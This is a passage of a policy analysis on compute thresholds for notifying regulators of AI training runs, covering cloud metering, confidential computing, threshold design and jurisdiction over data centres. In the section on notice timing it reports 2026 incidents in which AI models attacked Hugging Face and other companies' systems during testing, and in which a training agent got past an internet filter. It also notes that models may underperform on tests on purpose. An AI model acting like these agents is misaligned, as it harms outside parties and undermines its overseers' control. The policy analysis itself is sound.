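The methods above work best for pre-training, because reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference. A developer may use one group of chips to generate the model's attempts at tasks and another to update the weights. A classifier that examined only the first group could correctly label the work as inference without detecting that it was part of a training run.

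Rahman and Tajdari list conventional training and fine-tuning among their jobs, but not reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp don't list reinforcement learning either. Their accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning, which is a growing part of the work that regulators want to know about.

A provider could look at where chips send their results. Chips that generate attempts for training send them to other chips in the same cluster, while chips serving the public send them to users. This might distinguish the two, though a model that learns by using websites would also have a lot of outside traffic. Compute accounting is less vulnerable to this confusion because the bill includes both groups of chips. A regulator can still use it to establish that the customer had enough computing power for a reportable run, but not how much of that power went into one model.

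### Runs across several providers or sites

When a training run uses several data centres belonging to one provider, the provider can see the traffic between them. It also meters the data entering and leaving each site, which can suggest that machines elsewhere are taking part. If the run is split between providers, each can observe only part of it.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) concludes that regulators could probably detect training runs that a developer splits to stay below a threshold. The paper assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a leading model, and that these companies record the necessary measurements, identify their customers, and share reports on large jobs with each other or with a central body. The reports could use a code in place of each customer's name.

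Seferis and Fist also assume that few developers would accept a training run longer than 18 months; a typical run takes about 100 days. If avoiding detection made a run last three years or longer, they would count that as a success for oversight, because the model would be out of date when it was finished.

The argument is reasonable, but it isn't based on a test of an existing system. The paper acknowledges that companies only partly share this information today and that the main obstacle is political, since governments would have to agree on a procedure. The method also depends on reliable classification by each company. The conclusion does not apply to the Canadian developer if its two providers are in countries that do not exchange reports.

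Splitting a run between distant sites also makes training technically harder. Seferis and Fist cite experiments on models with up to a billion weights, far smaller than the leading models, and say it is unknown whether the approach would work at full scale. Scher and Thiergart expect progress to let many data centres work together on a single run. If they are right, a regulator would also have to pool records from many smaller providers, and the assumption of fewer than ten companies would no longer hold.

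### Companies that report on themselves

A company that trains models in its own data centres can measure its computing as well as any cloud provider, and it knows exactly what each job is for. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might have to keep the same records as providers with outside customers. Those records would be useful to an investigator later, but the company would be the only source of evidence about its own conduct.

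A cloud customer cannot normally change the readings that its provider takes from the hardware, but a company that owns the hardware can. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the readings are genuine. To trust an owner's readings, an inspector would need chips that the owner could not tamper with, a secure way to receive signed readings, and protection against anyone replacing the monitoring software.

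*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current chips provide little information an outsider can trust and that a skilled operator can modify them. The paper explores whether an inspector could instead learn something from how quickly a chip completes certain calculations and retrieves data from memory. The H100 has counters for its operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that engineers designed them for debugging, not for resisting a dishonest owner. It cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common.

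Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor avoids the problem because it belongs to the inspector and measures the power cable directly. But someone has to install it, and the regulator would probably have to continuously monitor it on site. That might be acceptable in a few very large data centres, perhaps for a sample of their chips.

Electricity records are easier to get and come from a different company. At full power, the 38,000 H100s in the example would use about 640,000 kilowatt-hours a day, not counting cooling or other equipment. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 a day. A regulator could use these records to confirm that a large cluster was busy, but not that it was training a model, because scientific simulations can use just as much power.

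### Proving facts about a run without revealing it

Confidential computing could let a developer prove facts about a training run while keeping its code and data secret. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

Suppose the Canadian developer wants to show that its largest run used 6×10^25 FLOP. It would load the training job into the protected area along with a small program, approved by the regulator, that counts operations. When the job finished, the hardware would produce the count, digitally signed with a secret key inside the chip. The regulator would check the signature to confirm that the approved program had run on genuine hardware. It would learn the total but nothing about the model. In principle, the same method could show that the developer had run a certain safety test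 or left out a certain dataset.

The basic hardware exists. In 2024, Heim and colleagues listed Nvidia's H100 and processors from AMD and Intel as examples of chips with protected areas, and said cloud companies were increasingly offering the feature. Methods for using it to prove facts to a regulator were much less developed. Several organisations were working on private audits of finished models, but researchers had done less on proving how much compute a training run used. One proposal for verifying the training data still required the developer to share sensitive information with the verifier. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature tools.

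Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that declared work is what the developer says it is and checking that there is no undeclared work. Confidential computing helps with the first task, but even a perfect proof about one run does not rule out an undeclared run on neighboring chips.

Billing records could help with the second task. Without seeing any code, a regulator could compare the chip-hours billed with those the developer had accounted for, as in the treaty checks described earlier. But a provider's bill would cover only the chips the developer rented from that provider.

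## Is training compute the right trigger for a notification?

Training compute is one of the few facts about an AI model that an outsider can check from billing records. It is a useful trigger only if it helps identify the models that deserve a regulator's attention. Researchers set out the main arguments in 2024, when hardly any models had crossed a legal threshold, and some of their assumptions about training are now out of date.

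### A first filter

Sastry and colleagues argued that compute suits regulation partly because it is easy to quantify. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) built on this argument to defend thresholds.

Three steps connect training compute to danger. First, a model trained with more compute usually has a lower "loss", meaning it makes smaller errors when it predicts text. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. Second, models with a lower loss are usually more capable. Third, more capable models can do more damage if somebody misuses them or they fail in an important job. None of these steps is certain, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

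They still think it is the best first filter available. A developer can calculate the total before training starts. Cheating is expensive, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. The cost of compute also means that a high threshold leaves universities and small companies alone. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, ten times as much as 10^25. (The assumptions used earlier for the 38,000 H100s give more than twice that.)

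A filter does not have to be accurate if its consequences are minor. Heim and Koessler's rule is to attach light duties to crude measures and reserve demanding duties for better ones. US environmental regulators do this when they check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before beginning a full risk assessment. A notice containing a compute estimate is about as light as a duty can be. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly sees little downside in requiring developers to register large models, but says that rules on how companies may deploy a model would need a careful weighing of costs and benefits.

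### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that existing thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", arguing that the relationship between compute and ability changes too quickly for a fixed number to capture. For example, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a system that could recognise cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. More recently, Aya 23, a language model with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

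The BLOOM comparison is weaker than it looks because it is based on the number of weights, not the number of training operations. A model with 8 billion weights uses as much training compute as BLOOM if its developer trains it on 22 times as much text. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists neither model in the comparison among those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the comparison is also weak evidence about the largest models. The general point about better methods and data still holds.

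Hooker also complained that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Researchers have not settled on a number either. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which specify thresholds. Those four would ban training at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

Some of the harms Hooker describes, such as toxic text and leaks of personal data, already occur in models far below any threshold. Heim and Koessler agree that rules on privacy, copyright and discrimination should not depend on compute. But they think she misjudged what thresholds are for, since the EU lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold is harmless. That reply is fair where the threshold mainly triggers a notice and an assessment, but it does not address dangerous models below the threshold.

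The weakness of training compute as a trigger is clearest for specialised biological models. Heim and Koessler say that tools for tasks such as predicting the shape of proteins generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that good data matters much more to their performance. The revoked American order set a lower threshold for biological models, but Heim and Koessler were unsure whether any compute threshold made sense for them, partly because so many laboratories could afford to cross it.

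### How many models a threshold catches

In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported training compute above 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders had estimated that a few others exceeded that level, and no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it thinks used at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might have. The newest models on its list are from mid-2025.

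These are rough counts. For eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI gives no figure and relies on the model's performance and the developer's hardware. For many others, it estimates compute from test scores. On models whose compute it knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figure for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6×10^25, so with a typical error the model could be on either side of the EU threshold. Outsiders cannot settle such cases, which is a reason to ask the developer.

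Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above the higher threshold of 10^26. It forecast about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and 235 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528. It counted only notable models that had a new training run, so a law that covered every modified version would apply to more models.

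The forecast dates from May 2025. There seems to be no public count to test it against, and no public estimate of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026.

If the middle forecast is right, developers will notify a regulator of roughly 70 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP each year between 2027 and 2030, or a little more than one a week. A small office could read that many notices, but evaluating that many models would be much harder. The European Commission added 38 people to its AI Office in the summer of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, and they have many other duties.

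As training runs grow, a fixed threshold also comes to cover models behind the frontier. In 2024 Heim and Koessler described models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations as the frontier, and anything larger as beyond it. By that measure, the EU had chosen to regulate the most advanced models of the day, and the United States only future ones. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6×10^26. If the largest runs grew from there by a factor of 4.6 a year, the rate in Epoch AI's middle scenario, they would reach about 7.5×10^27 by December 2026. This figure is a guess based on a trend, but it is 750 times the EU threshold and 75 times California's. At that scale, both laws would cover many models well behind the frontier without legislators having decided to include them.

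The price of computing is falling too. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, 10^26 operations would cost as much in 2031 as 10^25 did in 2024, and a threshold written for giant companies would begin to cover much smaller ones.

### Capable models below the threshold

Better training methods cause the opposite problem. If they produce the same ability with less compute, models as capable as today's largest will fall below the threshold. Suppose the first model with some worrying ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train. The table shows how much compute a later model with the same ability would take if training efficiency improved threefold or sixfold each year. Scher and colleagues used the threefold estimate for their draft treaty, and sixfold is a faster assumption for comparison.

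| Time after the first model | Compute needed if efficiency improves 3 times a year | Compute needed if it improves 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3×10^25 FLOP | 1.7×10^25 FLOP |
| 2 years | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | 2.8×10^24 FLOP |
| 3 years | 3.7×10^24 FLOP | 4.6×10^23 FLOP |

California's threshold would miss the later models almost at once. The EU's would catch them for about 25 months at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one. These dates are rough. Heim and Koessler noted that only a few papers had measured this kind of progress, and that researchers did not agree on which test of ability to use.

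A threshold can still be useful under these conditions if the first model to reach a new ability usually needs a very large training run. The government then learns about that model from the notice and has a year or two to prepare before others can match it with less compute. Heim and Koessler add that society may get better at coping with a given level of ability, which would make the later models matter less. But if a government wants to know about every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, a fixed threshold will start to miss some of them fairly soon.

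*The Closing Window* (2026) states that thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and any model that a developer can train below the threshold is harmless. Better efficiency could let developers train harmful models below the threshold. They could also avoid large, monitored clusters by spreading training across many small sites. To detect this, the paper suggests that internet service providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a competent adversary might disguise them.

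Even at the frontier, newer models do not always use more compute. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4×10^25 FLOP, but marks the figure as low-precision. If both estimates are right, neither training run reached 10^26 FLOP. One example does not overturn the general link between compute and ability, but it suggests that regulators cannot count on each new flagship model using more training compute than the last.

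### Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

The 2024 defence of thresholds now looks weakest on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training because later training usually took about 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Cursor's figure for Composer 2.5 is far higher, with later training making up 85% of total compute. If a model with the same proportions took 10^26 FLOP in all, a rule that counted only pre-training would record 1.5×10^25 FLOP.

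The EU and California both count later training, and that now looks like the better choice. But as Heim and Koessler foresaw, developers and their customers may retrain the same model many times, so the total keeps changing and may include training by several companies. Also, the scaling laws behind the argument for using compute as a trigger describe pre-training, so there is less evidence that an operation used for reinforcement learning adds the same amount of risk as one used for pre-training.

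Inference is harder to cover with a threshold. A company can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason longer, or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as one trained above it. According to *Beyond Training*, no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to inference.

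Using a trained model takes very little compute compared with training it. For example, a model with 100 billion weights that took 10^25 FLOP to train uses about two operations per weight for each token, so a 10,000-token answer takes about 2×10^15 FLOP. A user could have it attempt one difficult problem a thousand times for 2×10^18 FLOP, one five-millionth of the training compute. Providers would not notice a job that small, and a threshold low enough to include it would not be sensible.

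Extra inference has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of the compute if given 100,000 times the usual amount, but it also reproduces results in which performance kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase. Counting inference towards the threshold would also make a model's coverage depend on how each customer used it, which a developer could not report before training. The developer could report how much inference it planned to use in its own tests, which would give the regulator some idea of what the model could do with extra inference.

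Distillation also produces capable models with little additional compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats it as a way to stay below thresholds entirely. A duty to notify when training begins is less vulnerable to this than a duty to notify at release, because a company that trains the large parent model must give notice of that run even if it only ever sells the small copy. This doesn't help when another company trained the parent. The Canadian developer in the running example could train a model on the outputs of an American company's system, and the large run would count toward the American company's total.

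### When the notice should arrive

In the running example, the Canadian developer trains for 90 days. If it then tests the model for another three months before release, a report filed at release would reach the authorities about six months after the run began. In 2026, several models caused harm within a similar period.

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were in internal testing. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Financial Express reports that both companies voluntarily told the European Commission about the incidents before making them public. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that companies should not put a system on the market if they think it is very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen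 KI-Angriffen*. This advice is sensible but would not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack did not depend on a product launch.

Training itself can go wrong in a similar way. On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. In reinforcement learning, unlike in pre-training, a model may run programs, use websites and work with other agents, so a mistake in the test environment can affect people outside the company.

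These incidents do not prove that a compute notice would have prevented anything. A regulator that knew the size of OpenAI's run would not have known about a weak filter, but it would have known that a large model was coming and could have asked how the company planned to contain it. Heim and Koessler give another reason for early notice: thieves can steal a model's weights during training. A developer that has estimated its compute in advance can strengthen its security before the weights are worth stealing.

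The usual objection to early notice is that plans change. For example, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After the September incident, it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. A notice sent in July about a run planned for August would have been wrong within weeks.

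This is a reason to let developers correct a notice, not to delay it. Updates would also help verify announced pauses. When a company says it has paused training, the public has only its word. An authority that had the original notice could ask for a revised date and compare it with the compute provider's records. Those records might still be ambiguous, because a cluster that has stopped training could be busy running models for customers.

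The growth of reinforcement learning suggests that developers should also send the regulator a short update before a model first uses tools, because the EU's notice may arrive months earlier. The update would reach the regulator when the model is about to become more dangerous. Developers already know when that stage will begin, so the extra work would be small.

### Company size and users

A law could cover every developer above a certain size, regardless of how much compute it uses. California already uses an annual revenue threshold of $500 million to decide which developers have heavier duties. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, and a revenue threshold does not become outdated as training methods improve. A developer could not avoid the law by distilling its models or splitting its training runs.

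But revenue is a poor guide to what a company is training. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors may sell nothing for years, and a government laboratory may never sell anything. An international agreement based on revenue would be simple to administer, but it would cover a private American company and might miss a state-funded Chinese one, and rivals would notice the unfairness. Governments would also need to decide whether to count worldwide revenue or only AI revenue.

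A model's number of users cannot trigger a notice of training, because nobody knows it before release. Heim and Koessler think the measure could still help to catch widely used models that took little compute. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act lets the Commission consider user numbers when it classifies models.

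### Tests of what the model can do

Capability tests measure something closer to what governments worry about than training compute does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as a better proxy for risk than compute, and as easier to evaluate than risk itself. It suggests that regulators could first decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level. Such a test could flag a biological model trained with little compute while clearing a huge but harmless model.

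Abilities can be tested only once a model exists. Heim and Koessler add that small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and that it is very hard to prove a model lacks an ability. Developers can choose tests that favor their models, and a model may perform badly on purpose. Abilities can be forecast before training, but forecasters disagree so much that Heim and Koessler consider the forecasts unreliable.

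"Effective compute" tries to combine the two approaches by adjusting the number of operations for improvements in training methods. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as older ones, would count as 3×10^25. This would correct for the shrinking figures in the table above. But regulators would have to agree on which ability to measure and how much the methods had improved, and a developer would have to reveal some of its secrets to prove its figure. Heim and Koessler recommended against using effective compute in regulation.

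Capability tests would be a demanding basis for an agreement between countries. Governments would need to use the same tests, and one country would have to accept another's results or get access to the model. A test of whether a model can attack power grids is also sensitive. Britain and Canada might manage to share such a test, but the United States and China would find it much harder, and each could suspect the other of preparing its models to pass.

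### Thresholds that move

Most people in this debate think any threshold will need revision, but they disagree on whether to raise or lower it. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because capable models need less compute, but also a reason to raise it, because more small companies can train models that cross it. Heim and Koessler would also raise the threshold if regulators learned that the models above it were safe. They thought the American threshold needed a review at least every couple of months, which is far faster than the EU has acted.

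Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to a percentile of the models released that year, with an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on her essay, also recommends dynamic thresholds. Hooker led Cohere's research laboratory at the time, and Cohere develops AI models, so the company had a stake in which models the law would cover.

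A threshold that follows the frontier would keep the number of notices manageable, but models as dangerous as those it once covered would fall below it. Suppose the law set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run. With Grok-3 as the largest, it would be 4.6×10^25 FLOP. If the largest run grew 4.6 times in a year, the threshold would rise to about 2.1×10^26. If training also became three times as efficient that year, a developer could match a model trained at the old threshold with only 1.5×10^25 FLOP, about a fourteenth of the new threshold. The gap would grow by the same factor every year if both trends continued. A threshold of this kind would also have to use the previous year's figures, because a developer planning a run in March cannot know what other companies will release by December.

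An automatic formula might suit countries that don't want to renegotiate the threshold, but they would need an accurate figure for the largest training run in the world. A government could distort the threshold by leaving out a secret project. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* prefers a panel of experts that meets regularly to revise the limits. A panel can consider evidence that a formula leaves out, but each country would have to accept changes that it might have voted against.

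Combining triggers avoids some of these disputes. A compute threshold would determine who sends a notice, and each country would then use its own tests to decide what happens next. Heim and Koessler favour this order, and the EU partly follows it. South Korea instead applies its duties only to systems that pass the compute threshold and meet its other conditions. This limits the number of companies covered, but a foreign regulator could not tell from a model's training compute alone whether Korea would have any information about it.

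## Which states have legal reach over the compute, and does training move to avoid rules?

A government can set any compute threshold it likes, but it can enforce it only against companies within its legal reach. How much one state can do alone therefore depends on how many of the world's AI chips it has some authority over, and on whether developers would move training to machines outside that authority.

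### Several claims on one data centre

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may regulate conduct. The territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct that occurs within its borders or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls such a legal basis a "jurisdictional hook" and studies the hooks that governments have through the companies that operate data centres.

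Suppose a Chinese company operates a data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips. Malaysia can claim authority over the site because it is on Malaysian soil, and China over the operator because it is a Chinese company. The United States can attach conditions to the chips under its export law because an American company designed them. If a Canadian company rents the computing power and sells its model in Europe, Canada and the EU can also claim authority over that company, though not over the machines.

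The American claim over the chips does not fit neatly under either principle, since a chip has no nationality in the way a company does. When the operator is also American, as in the running example, the US government can also reach the machines through the operator. This route is better for getting usage records, because the operator meters each chip's use every hour, while the manufacturer does not normally know what happens to a chip after the sale.

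According to Richardson and colleagues, whether a government's legal claim over compute gives it control depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation, and existing agreements with other states. For example, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold recount in *AI regulation* that an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails it stored in Europe. Although Microsoft was an American company, the government could not rely on that to get the emails until Congress passed the CLOUD Act. A US demand for training-run records from Malaysia might likewise need a new law. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would also have to negotiate such claims with the host countries, as it did after the CLOUD Act.

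### Who operates data centres outside the United States

To estimate how often these legal hooks exist, Richardson and colleagues compiled a dataset of 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion in total. They recorded where each project's operator came from, if they could find out.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
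|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than one project in five, but these include many of the most expensive ones. In 26 countries, all the investment with a known operator involved an American company. In eight countries, mostly in Africa and South Asia, all of it involved a Chinese company. American and Chinese companies overlapped in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

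These figures are rough. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024 and used only public sources, which contain little information about China. They included projects that companies had announced but not built. They used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, although land, labour and imported equipment cost more in some countries than in others. To find projects, they asked a search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", a wording that may have skewed the sample towards projects with government backing.

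The researchers counted as operators both firms that run a building and firms that sell cloud services. Their list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power to other companies. A government that demanded records from Equinix might learn how much electricity a tenant used but not who was renting the tenant's chips.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the rest, the US government has a possible claim on about 76% of the total:

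**0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76**

Using the AI share of 56% instead of 48% raises the US share from 76% to 80%. Both calculations treat every project without a known operator as beyond American reach. Where the researchers identified an operator, American companies accounted for about 75% of the value. If the same were true of the unidentified projects, the US share would rise from 76% to more than 88%. Counting the Chinese data centres missing from the data would lower it. The 54% is also an estimate for very large data centres of all kinds, many of which have little to do with AI.

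### Where the chips are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, using data on about 500 AI supercomputers. To count, a system had to be on a single campus, use chips suited to training large models, and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it started up. By March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, once important in supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

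The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, but Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is still broadly representative. The dataset includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, and those systems matter most here.

The pattern of ownership is similar. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The total American share must be higher, because other American companies such as CoreWeave own large numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. That is well below the 15% in Pilz and colleagues' data, but the two figures measure different things at different times, and the Chinese share had been falling.

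The older cloud census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues counts locations, whatever their size. In October 2023 it found 27 cloud regions with AI chips in China and 22 in the United States, but the Chinese ones mostly offered the V100, a chip from 2017, so the higher count doesn't show that China had more computing power. Customers of the six big cloud companies could rent the H100, the most powerful of the five Nvidia chips in the census, only in the United States and the Netherlands. Fifteen countries other than the United States and China offered the A100, the previous flagship. The rest had only V100s or no AI chips. The more recent count reported by ITPro found hardware suited to training in 24 countries, so the better chips have spread.

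| Source | What it counts | Date | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Performance of AI supercomputers, by location | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Epoch AI | AI compute, by owner's nationality | End of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | Up to 24% |
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues | Cloud regions with AI chips | October 2023 | 22% | 27% | 51% |

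None of these figures measures the share of large training runs. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI laboratories. But those laboratories' suppliers are mainly American. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. American legal reach over the largest runs is therefore probably greater than the general figures suggest.

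### What lets a training run move, and what holds it in place

Training does not have to happen near the people who will use the model. A chatbot's users may notice a delay if each answer crosses an ocean, but nobody is waiting for each training step. The developer has to send its data to the site and collect the weights at the end. At four bytes per token, 17 trillion tokens of text take up 68 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in about 15 hours. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take under three minutes to send back.

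The machines are much harder to move than the data. In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer was xAI's Colossus, which Pilz and colleagues estimate had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. At the same ratios, the running example's 38,000 chips would need 57 megawatts and cost about $1.3 billion to buy, against $164 million for the 90-day rental. A developer that rents can therefore leave when its contract ends, while one that has bought its own cluster has a strong reason to stay and comply.

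Electricity supply may determine where the very largest training runs take place. Many countries could supply 57 megawatts to one site. But if the trends that Pilz and colleagues measured continue, the leading system will need 9 gigawatts by June 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Few places could supply that, which would limit a developer's choice of countries. However, Pilz and colleagues expect the power shortage to push companies towards splitting a run across several sites. A developer able to do this could use smaller sites in more countries.

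A developer can also move training only to places where someone else has already installed the chips. In Richardson and colleagues' dataset, 12% of projects had suffered serious delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, and Malaysia's rate was above average. New supplies of advanced chips to local companies in Malaysia and Brazil now need US approval. The developer also has to trust the site with its model weights, which might be worth more than the cluster. A country with no reporting rule may also have weak protection against theft, or a government that wants the weights for itself.

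### Chinese customers in Southeast Asia

The best-known case of computing moving across a border in response to a rule involves Chinese companies. US export controls kept them from buying advanced chips, but until the rule of November 2026 they could apparently still rent them abroad. According to National Law Review, after the controls took effect, demand collapsed in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to sell computing back to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, though their economies rank far lower by size.

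According to the 2023 census, the big cloud companies' regions in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand offered only V100s that October, while Singapore had A100s at two locations. Within about two years, these countries had gone from playing a minor part in AI computing to being a central concern of American export policy. Much of the growth in computing capacity over that time may have been outside the big public clouds.

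The episode is good evidence that companies can use large amounts of foreign computing without moving their staff or customers, but weaker evidence about how much of the growth came from the controls. National Law Review gives no figures for the Chinese share of the rentals and does not distinguish training from inference. It also says that some of the imported chips probably went on to China illegally. Malaysia's investment boom began in 2021, before the strictest controls, and some of the demand came from elsewhere.

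Trade data could answer part of this question. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database, updated in November 2026, that uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where AI chips are. But customs records show only which country imported a chip, so they would not show a Chinese tenant in Johor.

### Data rules and new data centres

Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, tried to measure more systematically whether laws change where data centres go. They studied laws that restrict sending personal data abroad. These laws may require companies to process more data inside the country that adopts them, so one would expect more data centres there.

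Kässi and Lehdonvirta used an event study, which lines up countries by the year they changed their law and compares the years before and after. More than 60 countries adopted rules at least as strict as the EU's data protection regulation between 2010 and 2024. The researchers compared new data centres in those countries with new data centres in countries that had not yet adopted such rules or never did.

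On average, countries that tightened their rules gained 0.83 extra data centres a year, with a standard error of 1.25. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 fewer data centres to 3.3 more, so the true effect could be a large gain, no change or a loss. Countries with above-median GDP showed a clearer gain of about 1.2 data centres a year, or 40% more than before, with a standard error of 0.34. Smaller economies showed no measurable change. The researchers divided the countries in several ways, so one clear subgroup result is less convincing than it would be if they had tested only that split.

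They also tested whether a country's gain came at its neighbours' expense and found no sign that it did. The test could not detect movement between distant places, such as from Europe to the United States, the kind that matters most for training.

These laws draw data centres into a country by making it harder to process data abroad, whereas a reporting duty would, if anything, push customers out by making it slightly less attractive to use machines at home. The study also counts buildings of every kind, without including how much AI computing each one contains. It suggests that large countries can influence where companies build, but it cannot show how many developers would leave a country to avoid reporting.

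### Comply, leave or evade

In Lancieri and colleagues' model of that choice, a government first regulates an activity within its borders. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity abroad while still selling to customers in the first country. If many evade it, the government can tolerate this or extend its law to conduct abroad.

Whether a company moves training to avoid rules depends on the cost of complying and the cost of evasion. Evasion costs more for a business that depends on large physical assets, which the government can seize, than for one that can deliver its product over the internet. AI training requires a data centre, which is a large physical asset, but a developer that rents one has nothing for the government to seize and can easily send the finished model anywhere. The provider that owns the data centre cannot evade the rules as easily,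 which is an argument for placing the reporting duty on it.

Lancieri and colleagues' closest example to AI training is Google Books. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and showed extracts to readers in Europe, where the same scanning might have been illegal. They think AI developers may have a similar reason to train outside the EU, since it is unclear whether European copyright law covers training abroad.

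A developer that intends to sell its model in the EU owes the EU's compute notice wherever it trains, so moving the run to Malaysia would not avoid it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that the AI Act holds foreign developers to the same obligations as European ones and requires them to appoint a representative in the EU. The paper argues that companies can still find ways around the Act. The simplest is to stay out of the European market. Apple and Meta have withheld AI models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation, though neither decision was about compute notices.

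Duties on compute providers are easier to avoid by moving training, because they depend on where the machines are or who operates them. If only Malaysia made providers report large customers, the Canadian developer could rent in Thailand. If the United States made American providers report large customers wherever they operate, moving to Thailand would not be enough, and the developer would have to find a non-American provider with 38,000 suitable chips.

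A host country might also court developers with light regulation, as Ireland courted multinationals with low taxes. Lancieri and colleagues point out that such a country shares in the companies' gains through jobs and exports, and that Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded to Ireland with their own incentives.

Lancieri and colleagues describe evasion as "relatively rare", even among companies that sell digital products. They give examples and reasoning for this but no count. Their claim fits the common observation that companies do not move every time a government passes a law, partly because they expect the government to pursue them if they do.

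### A report costs less than a ban

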